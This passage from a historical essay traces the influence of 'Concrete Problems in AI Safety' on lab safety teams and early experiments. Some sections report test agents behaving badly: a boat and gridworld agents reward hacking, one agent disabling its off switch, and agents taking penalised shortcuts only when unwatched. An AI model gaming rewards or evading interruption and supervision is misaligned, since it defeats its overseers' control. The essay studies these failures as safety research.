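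This makes OpenAI's spending on safety hard to measure. Amodei's GPT-3 project used 50–60% of the company's computing power, according to Big Technology, and cost tens of millions of dollars. That counts as spending on safety only if GPT-3 was safety research. Otherwise, some of the best-known people in safety were spending much of their time making AI more capable. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, which suggests that it was not safety research, though the people who built it may still have intended it to be.

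"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does little to explain the turn to scaling. None of its proposed experiments involves building a larger model, and it predicts that several of the problems will get worse as agents become more complex. The scaling work came from a belief about AI progress that Amodei had formed before he wrote the paper. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, he said that his group at OpenAI had believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues. One was that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end. The other was that models also needed alignment, because computing power alone does not teach a model what its values should be.

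### The departures of 2020 and 2021

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project likely to involve more research and less product development. By Hagey and Jin's count, nearly a dozen people left with the Amodeis, including Olah and Clark. The project became Anthropic.

Anthropic's founders have said that they left OpenAI over safety. Hagey and Jin, who interviewed current and former employees of both companies, found that power and credit mattered too. Amodei had been horrified in 2017 when OpenAI dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 staff, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. He later fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project, and felt that Altman played down his contributions. In his last weeks there, he wrote a memo distinguishing companies that sell products from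 those that work for the public good, and recommended a mix of 25% market and 75% public good. These accounts can all be true, but they mean that Anthropic's founding was not simply a result of the 2016 research agenda.

Altman said in the announcement that OpenAI's focus on research, "especially in the area of safety", had "never been stronger". He had an obvious reason to say so, since he was announcing the departure of his head of research. After Christiano also left in 2021, Schulman was the paper's only co-author still at OpenAI. Christiano has since returned as a member of the OpenAI Foundation board and its Safety and Security Committee.

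### Google Brain after Amodei

Google Brain had more of the paper's authors than any other laboratory, and Google announced the paper on its research blog, but publishing a safety agenda was not enough to create a safety team at Google Brain.

In January 2017, Dean (2017) reviewed the group's work over the past year in *The Google Brain Team*. In the section "AI Safety and Fairness", he describes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as outlining areas where there was "real and foundational research to be done". He says the group was making progress on one aspect of safety, the privacy of training data, and describes a method for preventing one form of discrimination in a trained model's predictions. He does not mention a safety team or any new experiment on side effects, reward hacking, oversight, exploration or distributional shift.

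Amodei and colleagues had listed privacy and fairness as related problems outside the paper's main topic, accidents, so Dean was using the word "safety" more broadly than they had. The rest of his review shows that this work was a small part of what the group did. Google Brain had 27 papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, and its robots made about 800,000 attempts to grasp objects in a single project.

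In July 2017 Amodei described Google Brain to Wiblin as a "more kind of decentralized group". He said that OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams, but of Google Brain he said only that "Chris Olah there thinks about safety." Google Brain probably never had a named safety team in this period. In a decentralised group, individual researchers could still choose to work on safety without one.

Olah worked mainly on interpretability, a line of research he had begun before the paper. In 2015 he helped to create DeepDream, a well-known way of visualising what a network has learned. His biography for MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar* says that he spent five years at Google Brain on interpretability and safety. In 2018 he became the second of the paper's three Google Brain authors to leave for OpenAI.

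### DeepMind's team and its agenda

Business Insider could not find out when DeepMind had formed its AI safety group, but reported that Krakovna, Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined it as research scientists. Krakovna announced on Twitter that she had "just joined DeepMind's AI safety group" with the other two, which suggests that the group already existed. The Future of Life Institute (2016) published her post about the paper on 22 June 2016, before she went to DeepMind, and Leike was a DeepMind author of the preference experiments a year later. DeepMind therefore probably hired the three between those dates, but the group could be older than the paper.

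Krakovna, Leike and Ortega had reasons to work on safety that did not depend on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, Krakovna traces her interest to graduate school, where she became involved in the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning and the long-term future. That involvement also led her to co-found the Institute. Leike was both a DeepMind researcher and a research associate at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. On his website, he asked how to design or learn a good objective function and how to give agents an incentive "to act in our best interests". These questions are close to the first part of the 2016 classification, but Bostrom and MIRI had been asking similar ones for years. Ortega had applied ideas from information theory and statistical mechanics to decision-making.

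In September 2018 Ortega and colleagues published the team's agenda, *Building safe artificial intelligence: specification, robustness, and assurance*. Specification means defining what a system is supposed to do, robustness means making it withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it while it runs. Side effects come under specification, while safe exploration and distributional shift come under robustness. Ortega and colleagues illustrated a badly specified goal with a boat-racing agent from an OpenAI experiment.

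The agenda shares several problems with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but the overlap is weaker evidence of borrowing than it seems, because safe exploration and distributional shift were established research topics before 2016. The term "side effects" is stronger evidence, because Armstrong's earlier discussion had called the subject "low impact". The overall structure came from DeepMind's own work. Leike and colleagues had already divided their gridworld problems into specification and robustness in 2017, and the agenda's assurance category includes the ability to interrupt a system, which Orseau and Armstrong had studied before the 2016 paper. DeepMind's researchers most likely took some of their list of problems, or at least its wording, from the paper and fitted it into their own scheme.

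By then DeepMind also had a second group for safe and robust AI, which worked on verifying neural networks and on adversarial examples. A count of the main safety team would therefore leave out some people who worked on distributional shift and related problems.

The vocabulary continued to change. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) lists "accidents" as only one of four areas of risk, and DeepMind concentrates on two others, deliberate misuse and misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal that people did not intend. Reward hacking, which DeepMind calls "specification gaming", now comes under misalignment. "Accidents" covers much less at DeepMind than it did in the 2016 paper, although two of the problems the paper described, reward hacking and oversight, remain central. Legg, who is an author of the 2025 document and leads the company's AGI Safety Council,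 was concerned about AI before any of these classifications existed.

### Money, advisers and progress in reinforcement learning

The funders of this work also had commitments that predated the paper. The Future of Life Institute supported Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, through grant 2015-143898, part of a programme that followed the open letter of January 2015. The institute therefore could not have cited the paper as a reason to fund him.

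Open Philanthropy had closer ties to Amodei and OpenAI. Amodei advised it on the effects of machine learning. In 2016 Karnofsky shared a house in San Francisco with Amodei and his sister Daniela, whom Karnofsky later married. Karnofsky also served on OpenAI's board. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's main donors were Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and began to increase its giving that year.

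The paper may have influenced some of that funding. Open Philanthropy had recommended it as a guide to the research it wanted to fund, but four of the authors were already advising Open Philanthropy and could have given it the same advice in person. A published agenda would have been more useful to funders who did not know the authors, and to applicants who wanted to know what Open Philanthropy would support.

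Technical progress is another possible cause of the safety teams, and it could also have led to the paper. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave the growing promise of reinforcement learning as a reason to study accidents. DeepMind's Atari-playing agents and AlphaGo had made the method much more prominent by the spring of 2016. This progress gave the labs a reason to hire people to study how such agents fail, and it gave those people agents to study.

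### Sequence and cause

The three laboratories compare as follows:

| Laboratory | Authors there in June 2016 | Main emphasis | Leaders' stated concern about advanced AI before the paper | Named safety team by July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | 3 | Many topics | Little on record | Probably not |
| OpenAI | 1, and Christiano part-time | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| DeepMind | 0 | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |

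OpenAI and DeepMind, the two laboratories with safety teams, had leaders who were already worried about advanced AI and were mainly interested in reinforcement learning. Google Brain had no such team, though it should have changed the most if "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had changed the laboratories where it was written. Because OpenAI and DeepMind shared both characteristics, this comparison can't show which mattered more. It also involves only three cases. Google Brain might have formed a team if Amodei had stayed, and DeepMind's team could have grown faster because of the paper even if it started earlier.

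At OpenAI, the order of events makes the paper's influence look more likely. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016, Amodei arrived in July, and a safety team followed within a year. But the same concern about AI that led to the paper also led some of its authors to take jobs where they could work on safety. The same team might have formed even if Amodei and Christiano had never published their list of problems. Brockman's attempt to recruit Amodei in 2015 and Christiano's internship support this possibility.

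Suppose OpenAI had an 80% chance of forming a safety team by mid-2017 without the paper and a 90% chance with it. If the paper could only have helped, and a team did form, there is a one-in-nine chance that it would not have formed without the paper, which added 10 of the 90 percentage points. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the more likely a team was without the paper, the less credit the paper deserves for it.

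The paper's influence also can't be fully separated from its authors' careers. Amodei might have found it harder to get permission to start a team, or to persuade a third person to join it, without a published agenda. If so, the paper had an effect through the authority it gave him. Evidence of this would have to come from someone who made those decisions, such as an OpenAI manager who approved a position because of the paper, or a recruit with no previous ties to the authors who applied after reading it.

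## The first experiments on the five problems, 2016 to 2020

Amodei and colleagues ended their discussion of each problem with a paragraph of possible experiments. Over the next four years, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere tried versions of most of them in video games, simulated robots and small grid worlds. Usually they put an agent in an environment built to produce a particular failure. An early failure at OpenAI was unplanned, however, and researchers were still using it as an example four years later.

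### Cart-pole tasks and a boat race

OpenAI added a modest set of safety tasks to Gym, its collection of practice environments. Leike and colleagues described them in 2017 as a few tasks on interruptibility and scalable oversight, all set in cart-pole, a pole-balancing task that the 2016 paper had suggested as a starting point for work on oversight. Interruptibility is not one of the five problems, and Orseau and Armstrong had already studied it. The tasks gave researchers a way to test agents but did not themselves show how agents behave.

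OpenAI's first finding of that kind came by accident. Its researchers were training agents on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward. They assumed a high score would mean a good race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

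The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Clark and Amodei.

DeepMind (2020) later described the fault as one of reward shaping, in which a designer gives an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can be safe if the designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and sets the reward for moving from s to s′ at γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose the discount factor γ is 1 and a boat leaves a point with potential 2, reaches one with potential 5 and circles back. It gains 3 on the way out and loses 3 on the way back, for a total of zero. In *CoastRunners*,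 the boat gained points each time it hit a target and never lost them, so it could keep raising its score by circling.

The boat race is better evidence that reward hacking occurs in ordinary work than a test built to provoke it would be, because nobody designed the game to trap an agent. It is still one case from one game, and anyone who watched the boat could see the problem. Amodei and colleagues had also already written that agents exploit glitches to win video games, so the phenomenon was not new. Clark and Amodei refer readers to the 2016 paper for a longer discussion. The agent would have circled the lagoon without that paper, but a team with no name for the problem might have dropped the game from its benchmark and written nothing about it.

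In the boat race, scoring points no longer corresponded to finishing, as in Goodhart's law. The boat's observations were accurate, so the race was not the delusion-box experiment that the paper had proposed.

Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies but tested none of them. An agent could imitate human players, learn from human judgements of its behaviour, or train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward. They warned that an agent using the third method might learn from racing games that leaving the road has only minor consequences, then assume the same in a setting where the consequences are serious. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. Amodei was soon involved in a much larger test of human feedback.

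### Learning a reward from comparisons

The experiments that Christiano and colleagues published in June 2017 were the closest of the early ones to what the 2016 paper had proposed. They ran tests on a simple pendulum, seven Atari games and several simulated robots. Christiano and Amodei, two of the 2016 paper's six authors, worked with a colleague at OpenAI and three researchers at DeepMind. They cite the 2016 paper, along with Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, for the worry that a system's objective may not match what people value.

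A person can't score every moment of a game that an agent plays for thousands of hours. In the experiments, people instead compared short clips, and a neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted its policy to obtain more of the reward that the model predicted.
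2. The program selected pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person picked the better clip, called them equally good or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, and its new predictions went to the agent.

The model never sees a score from the person, so it has to work backwards from the choices. Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards it predicts over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

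P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The difference between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other in much the same way. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, P is about 0.73. Training minimises the negative log of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. This loss is about 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a surprising choice changes the model more.

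People also make mistakes, even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The probability in the example falls to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71, and cannot exceed 0.95. Without this allowance, one careless click on an easy pair could badly distort the predicted rewards.

The researchers removed other hints about the task. In the usual robot environments, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent a hint about what to avoid. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about.

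With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on all eight simulated control tasks. The researchers also ran the method with artificial choices that always agreed with the true reward. Human choices ranged from half as efficient as these to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 artificial choices, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success.

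The Atari results, from 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. Agents trained on human feedback learned a good deal in most of the games, but the one playing Q\*bert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the true score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom earns a reward, whereas people gave credit for any progress toward overtaking.

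The researchers also taught simulated robots behaviors for which they had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. Because these tasks had no score, the researchers could check the results only by watching videos.

This showed that oversight could be cheap enough to use, which was the practical question in the 2016 paper. A contractor needed three to five seconds for each comparison. Five hours of this work cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Because the two costs were already comparable, the researchers expected diminishing returns from further reductions in human feedback.

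One test in the same study produced a failure that nobody had built into the environment. The researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The comparisons in this run were generated artificially, so human error was not the cause. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, where the reward model predicted poorly. The failure shows the risk of fixing a reward function in advance, which the 2016 paper had noted, and how a shift in the data can lead to reward hacking.

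The results with human feedback have some weaknesses. Each comes from a single run, and an author supplied the comparisons for two of the robots, as the authors did for the backflip. The basic method predates the 2016 paper. Other researchers had been training agents on human ratings and rankings for years, and Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the same approach as work from 2012, on a much larger scale. They asked for comparisons of the pairs on which three copies of the reward model disagreed most, an idea close to the 2016 paper's suggestion that an agent should choose which rewards to see. On some tasks this made performance worse than choosing pairs at random.

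A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), combined two of the remedies that Clark and Amodei had listed after the boat race. People first recorded several examples of how to play, then compared clips while the agent trained. Companies later used the same kind of comparison to train chatbots.

### DeepMind's gridworlds

DeepMind researchers had helped with the preference experiments, and in November 2017 Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published nine small test worlds covering eight safety problems. Each world is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, and the agent moves up, down, left or right at each step. In most worlds it earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

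The researchers tested two well-known algorithms, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best available actions. A2C adjusts its policy directly, using only the results of its current behaviour. The researchers trained each algorithm for a million steps from 20 random starting points, and they discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable.

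| Problem | What could go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptibility | The agent can press a button that disables its off switch | A2C pressed it; Rainbow was indifferent |
| Side effects | The shortest route pushes a box where nobody can retrieve it | Both ignored the box |
| Absent supervisor | A short cut carries a penalty only when someone is watching | Both took it when unwatched |
| Reward hacking (boat race) | Stepping back and forth over one arrow pays as well as a lap | Both stepped back and forth |
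| Reward hacking (tomatoes) | With a bucket on its head, the agent sees every plant as watered | Both used the bucket |
| Self-modification | Whisky earns 5 points but makes 90% of later moves random | Rainbow drank it |
| Distributional shift | A bridge over lava moves by one cell after training | Both did badly |
| Adversaries | An opponent predicts the agent's choice of box and puts the reward in the other | A2C coped; Rainbow got worse late in training |
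| Safe exploration | Water destroys the robot | Both reached the goal, after entering the water over 100 times |

The boat race is a copy of the *CoastRunners* case. The tomato world is the delusion box that the 2016 paper had called for, and it is a natural part of the environment, the form the paper had recommended. The agent earns reward for each tomato that looks watered. Wearing the bucket makes every tomato look watered, so the agent collects the maximum reward at every step while the plants dry out.

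This result was predictable from the rules alone. In the side-effect, supervisor and reward-hacking worlds, Leike and colleagues judged the agent by a performance function that it couldn't see, and neither algorithm had a way to infer it. They expected both to fail. They considered the objection that such tests are unfair, because the agent can't tell whether the bucket only changes its view or switches on a sprinkler. They replied that real reward functions will also contain mistakes, and that there are ways to give an agent the missing information, such as asking people. The worlds are therefore more useful for testing future remedies than for finding out how often agents fail.

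In the off-switch world, Rainbow was indifferent to interruption, as Orseau and Armstrong's proof about Q-learning had predicted. This held once the researchers had changed their code so that Rainbow learned from the action that actually took place instead of the one it had chosen. But the feature of Q-learning that made Rainbow indifferent to interruption hurt its performance in the whisky world. Q-learning estimates what an agent could achieve by following the best policy from then on, but a drunk agent can't follow that policy. A version of Rainbow with the Sarsa rule, which learns from the agent's real behaviour, avoided the whisky. A learning rule that is good for one safety problem can therefore be bad for another, which would have been hard to see if researchers had studied each problem separately.

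None of the 2016 paper's authors worked on "AI Safety Gridworlds", but three of the researchers who did, Legg, Orseau and Krakovna, had commented on the 2016 paper before publication. "AI Safety Gridworlds" credits that paper with the problem of side effects and also cites it for scalable oversight, which the gridworlds do not test. It cites the boat-race post for reward hacking, a 2009 book for distributional shift and a 2014 survey for safe exploration.

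### Penalties for side effects

Two later methods keep the 2016 paper's idea of a penalty for changing the environment, but measure the change by what the agent could still do afterwards. The first is relative reachability, which Krakovna and her DeepMind colleagues introduced in 2018. It asks how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state of the world. Suppose a state would take n′ steps to reach if the agent had done nothing, and takes n steps from where the agent is now. In a predictable environment, the penalty for that state is

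max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ)

and the method averages this over all states. Take γ as 0.9, and a state with an intact vase that would have been two steps away. If the agent only moves a chair, so that the state is now four steps away, the penalty is 0.81 − 0.66, or about 0.15. If it breaks the vase, the state is out of reach for good, γⁿ counts as zero, and the penalty is the full 0.81. The method thus distinguishes between damage and an inconvenience, which a simple count of changed objects does not.

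The second method, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with its task. For each of them, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the reward it could obtain in future if it took action a now, and Qᵢ(s, ∅), the reward it could obtain if it did nothing for one step. It then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × the average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

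where R is the task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is 0.1 and breaking a vase reduces the reward attainable on the only auxiliary goal from 8 to 3, the penalty is 0.5. An increase from 8 to 13 would cost the same, so this method also discourages an agent from gaining new abilities, while relative reachability counts only losses.

Researchers first tried both methods on grids with few states. Relative reachability is hard to use on larger ones, because it needs an estimate for every pair of states. In 2020 Turner and two colleagues at Oregon State University tested the second method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves among the cells and earns reward for creating grey ones or removing red ones. Green patterns stand in for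 the vases, since they have no effect on the reward and are easy to destroy. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with what would have been there if the agent had never acted.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal with no human meaning. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. On the easiest task, the penalised agent caused 27.8% of the side effects caused by an agent that used PPO, a standard algorithm, without a penalty, and it earned more reward. On another task, side effects fell by only a quarter. The researchers suspect that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to reach, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage.

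They also tested the simple penalty on differences from the starting state. It prevented side effects well when the green patterns stayed still, and on two tasks it prevented more than the auxiliary goal did. When the researchers added sources that kept producing yellow cells at random, the agent with the simple penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. The agent with the auxiliary goal earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. The result fits Amodei and colleagues' argument against such a penalty in a changing environment, although this agent failed by wandering rather than by resisting change.

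"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had proposed using a new layout for each episode. In the main SafeLife tests, the researchers trained and evaluated each agent on the same eight generated layouts. They then tried a new layout for each episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of layouts, but the penalised agent still caused fewer than the ordinary one. When the researchers raised λ too far, the penalised agent stopped moving.

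DeepMind continued with small grids, where it is easier to see why a method works. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) took the problem and its name from the 2016 paper and gave an agent extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. In their example, breaking a vase is bad because someone may want to put flowers in it. On its own, this reward can give the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it, because eating the food would make any later task involving it impossible. The researchers removed this incentive by ignoring future tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They proved that the correction works in predictable environments, and it also worked in their grid experiments.

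They also found a new fault in an earlier remedy. To stop an agent from putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, researchers had begun to compare each state with a baseline, the state that would follow if the agent stopped acting one step earlier, so that a rescued vase counts as normal. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will blow a vase over if the door stays open. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. The method can't distinguish undoing a rescue from undoing a hazard the agent created. The 2016 paper had noted that the choice of baseline was not straightforward, and four years later the researchers still left that choice to future work.

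### Safety Gym

The 2016 paper had proposed a collection of environments for testing safe exploration, and OpenAI released one in November 2019. Amodei created it with Joshua Achiam and Alex Ray, and they cite the 2016 paper as one of several works on safe exploration, including others from 2008 and 2012.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine too low, the car earns the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. If the fine is too high, the car may never learn to drive. With constrained reinforcement learning, the designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and let the training program adjust the fine until the car meets it. In general terms, the agent maximises its reward subject to a limit d on the expected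 total of a separate cost. In the most common version, the fine corresponds to a penalty weight λ, which the program raises while the cost is over the limit and lowers while it is under.

Safety Gym has three simulated robots: a point, a car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. Their tasks are to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as forbidden areas, moving objects and fragile blocks called vases. It has 18 environments with costs, and the layout changes at the start of each episode. The designers have to list everything that counts as unsafe, so the vases no longer test whether an agent avoids damage that nobody mentioned. Some of the easier environments contain a vase that the agent can hit without incurring a cost.

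*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, compared five algorithms with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. It ran each algorithm three times in every environment and reported the results relative to standard PPO, which ignored whether steps were unsafe. With an adjustable penalty for unsafe steps, PPO exceeded the limit by only 2.6% as much as standard PPO, but earned only 24% of the reward. TRPO, an older algorithm, did slightly better with the same kind of penalty. Doggo, a simulated robot, could learn to walk and reach its goals when unsafe steps weren't penalized. With the penalty it earned almost no reward, apparently because the easiest way to avoid unsafe steps was to do very little.

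Achiam and others had published the fifth algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, in 2017. It kept 78% of the reward but broke the limit in nearly all the environments, which contradicted the earlier finding that it was better than adjustable penalties. This result makes the comparison more credible, since Achiam helped run it and had reason to hope for a different one.

When OpenAI announced the 2016 paper, it asked whether an agent could learn to get around "without ever falling off a ledge". Safety Gym fell far short of that, since an agent that kept exactly to the limit throughout 10 million training steps would still have taken 250,000 unsafe ones. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that agents trained with the standard methods they tested have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, and thought that agents with a memory or a model of their environment might do better.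 The hazards were also all physical, while the 2016 paper had called for abstract ones as well.

Some safety researchers objected to using constraints at all. They argued that designers who make mistakes in reward functions will also make mistakes in cost functions, so constraints only move the mistakes from one to the other. The team replied that a system could learn costs from people the same way it learns rewards, and that rules about what to avoid should carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. The team had not tested either claim.

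### The missing speech recogniser

DeepMind's lava world was a much simpler test of distributional shift than the speech recogniser that the 2016 paper had proposed. An agent learned to cross a bridge over lava on one map, and the researchers then moved the bridge up or down by one cell. A run that reaches the goal scores 50 minus the number of steps, and a run spent bumping into a wall scores −100. On the altered maps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents walked straight into the lava, and others pushed against the same wall until time ran out.

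The poor scores are not surprising, because the agents had trained on only one map and nothing in their training indicated that it might change. Leike and colleagues chose this design because an agent trained on many maps would not have faced a real shift. But the 2016 paper's main concern was whether an agent can recognise that it is in an unfamiliar situation, and the test measures only how well the agent performs.

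A 2019 study by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google came closer. They tested classifiers of images, text and advertising data on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The classifiers' confidence became less reliable as the difference grew, whichever method they used, although averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped. None of the 2016 paper's authors took part, and research on this question began long before that paper.

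### How the proposals fared

| Proposal in the 2016 paper | Nearest experiment | 2016 authors who took part | How the failure arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block past vases in new positions (side effects) | SafeLife tests, 2020 | None | Built into the game |
| A delusion box that belongs to the environment (reward hacking) | Tomato gridworld, 2017 | None | Built into the grid |
| None, but relevant to reward hacking | *CoastRunners* boat race, 2016 | Amodei | Unplanned |
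| Cart-pole, then Atari, then robots with human rewards (scalable oversight) | Human comparisons, 2017 | Christiano, Amodei | Unplanned, on Pong |
| Many environments with foreseeable traps (safe exploration) | Safety Gym, 2019 | Amodei | Built into the environments |
| A speech recogniser with accurate confidence (distributional shift) | Lava gridworld, 2017; Google's classifier tests, 2019 | None | Researchers changed the map or data |

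Amodei told Baum in August 2016 that he would follow the agenda with papers that tackled the problems in real systems. By the end of 2019 he had helped publish work on three of the five problems, most of it in games and simulations. One exception was *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, which used human comparisons to fine-tune a language model. Amodei might have done this research without first writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so his experiments are weak evidence that the 2016 paper influenced anyone.

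DeepMind's work on side effects is better evidence of the paper's influence. DeepMind's researchers had not written the paper, and they had their own reasons to study interruption, exploration and faulty rewards. Yet they adopted its name for side effects, used its example of a robot carrying a box past a vase, and still cited the paper for the problem in 2020.

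## Citations, paper counts and surveys of researchers

Many researchers outside DeepMind have cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" too. The paper had 3,661 citations on Google Scholar, or about 400 a year since publication, according to an online review available by August 2025. The total has presumably risen since.

The citation count shows that the paper is widely known, but some of the citations come from studies it did not influence. An author may finish a study and then cite a famous paper in the introduction to show that the subject is respectable. Google Scholar counts that citation the same as one from Leike and colleagues, who built a test environment for a problem they credited to the paper.

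A citation can also give a paper too much credit. Interpretability is not one of the five problems in the 2016 paper, and Olah was already working on it, but Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that it emerged from the 2016 agenda. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post, asserts a "clear lineage" from the 2016 paper to the 2017 human-preference experiments, although Christiano named other sources for the method. Roytburg and Miller consider citations an imperfect signal of how researchers receive a work, and they analysed co-authorship instead.

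### Safety papers by topic

Another approach is to count papers by topic. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They mainly wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and to find out they also had to sort the safety papers by topic. They found no safety paper whose abstract names Black communities.

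A language model classified each paper, based on its title and abstract, as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second model, with longer instructions, then checked whether safety was a main goal of the paper and assigned it a topic. This left 2,182 safety papers. When Silva and Oduro repeated the work on a sample with a model from another company, the two models agreed on the broad topic 85% of the time. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main goal, but this is less impressive because most papers passed that check, so two models would often agree by chance.

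The share of safety papers about interpretability fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The share about agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, which MIRI had pursued, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. However, the 2020 shares, which Silva and Oduro mark as unstable, come from only 34 papers, 19 on interpretability and 6 on agent foundations, so a single paper changes a share by about three percentage points. In 2025 there were 1,282 safety papers, about 417 of them on interpretability and 8 on agent foundations. Both topics had more papers in 2025 than in 2020, but research on attacking, defending and constraining models grew much faster, from 18% of the total to 60%.

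Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals and preprints (papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal or conference), so they may have missed much of the theoretical work. Their agent-foundations figures therefore don't establish that Amodei's approach prevailed over MIRI's.

The five problems are hard to find in their categories:

| Problem in the 2016 paper | Nearest category in Silva and Oduro's scheme | Papers, 2020–2025 |
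|---|---|---|
| Side effects | None | No separate count |
| Reward hacking | None, though some work may come under alignment training | No separate count |
| Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | 113 |
| Safe exploration | None, though some work may come under general machine learning | No separate count |
| Distributional shift | Reliability, which they class outside safety | No separate count |

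Scalable oversight accounts for about 5% of the safety papers, compared with 35% for interpretability. This fits Olah's later criticism of the list, at least if the list is read as a forecast of what researchers would study. It doesn't show that the list's other four problems disappeared, because Silva and Oduro adapted their topics from research agendas published in 2025, one of them by Anthropic. A problem that had changed its name or moved to another field by then has no category of its own.

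Counts of safety papers depend heavily on the definition of safety. Amodei used a photograph of a black person that Google had mislabelled to explain distributional shift. Silva and Oduro class the robustness of narrow image systems as reliability and research on discrimination as ethics, so they would probably not count a paper about that error as safety research.

Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety that includes robustness and uncertainty. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Silva and Oduro's first model had classified only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. CSET, in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, called the term "a fuzzy catch-all". Any claim that safety research has grown or shrunk therefore needs a definition of safety.

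The dates are a bigger problem for judging the 2016 paper, because both studies begin in 2020 and leave out the first years after publication, when OpenAI and DeepMind ran most of the early experiments. The fastest growth came much later. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024. The forum post's keyword searches of preprints found a similar jump, from 890 to 2,191. The success of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, is a more likely cause than a paper from 2016.

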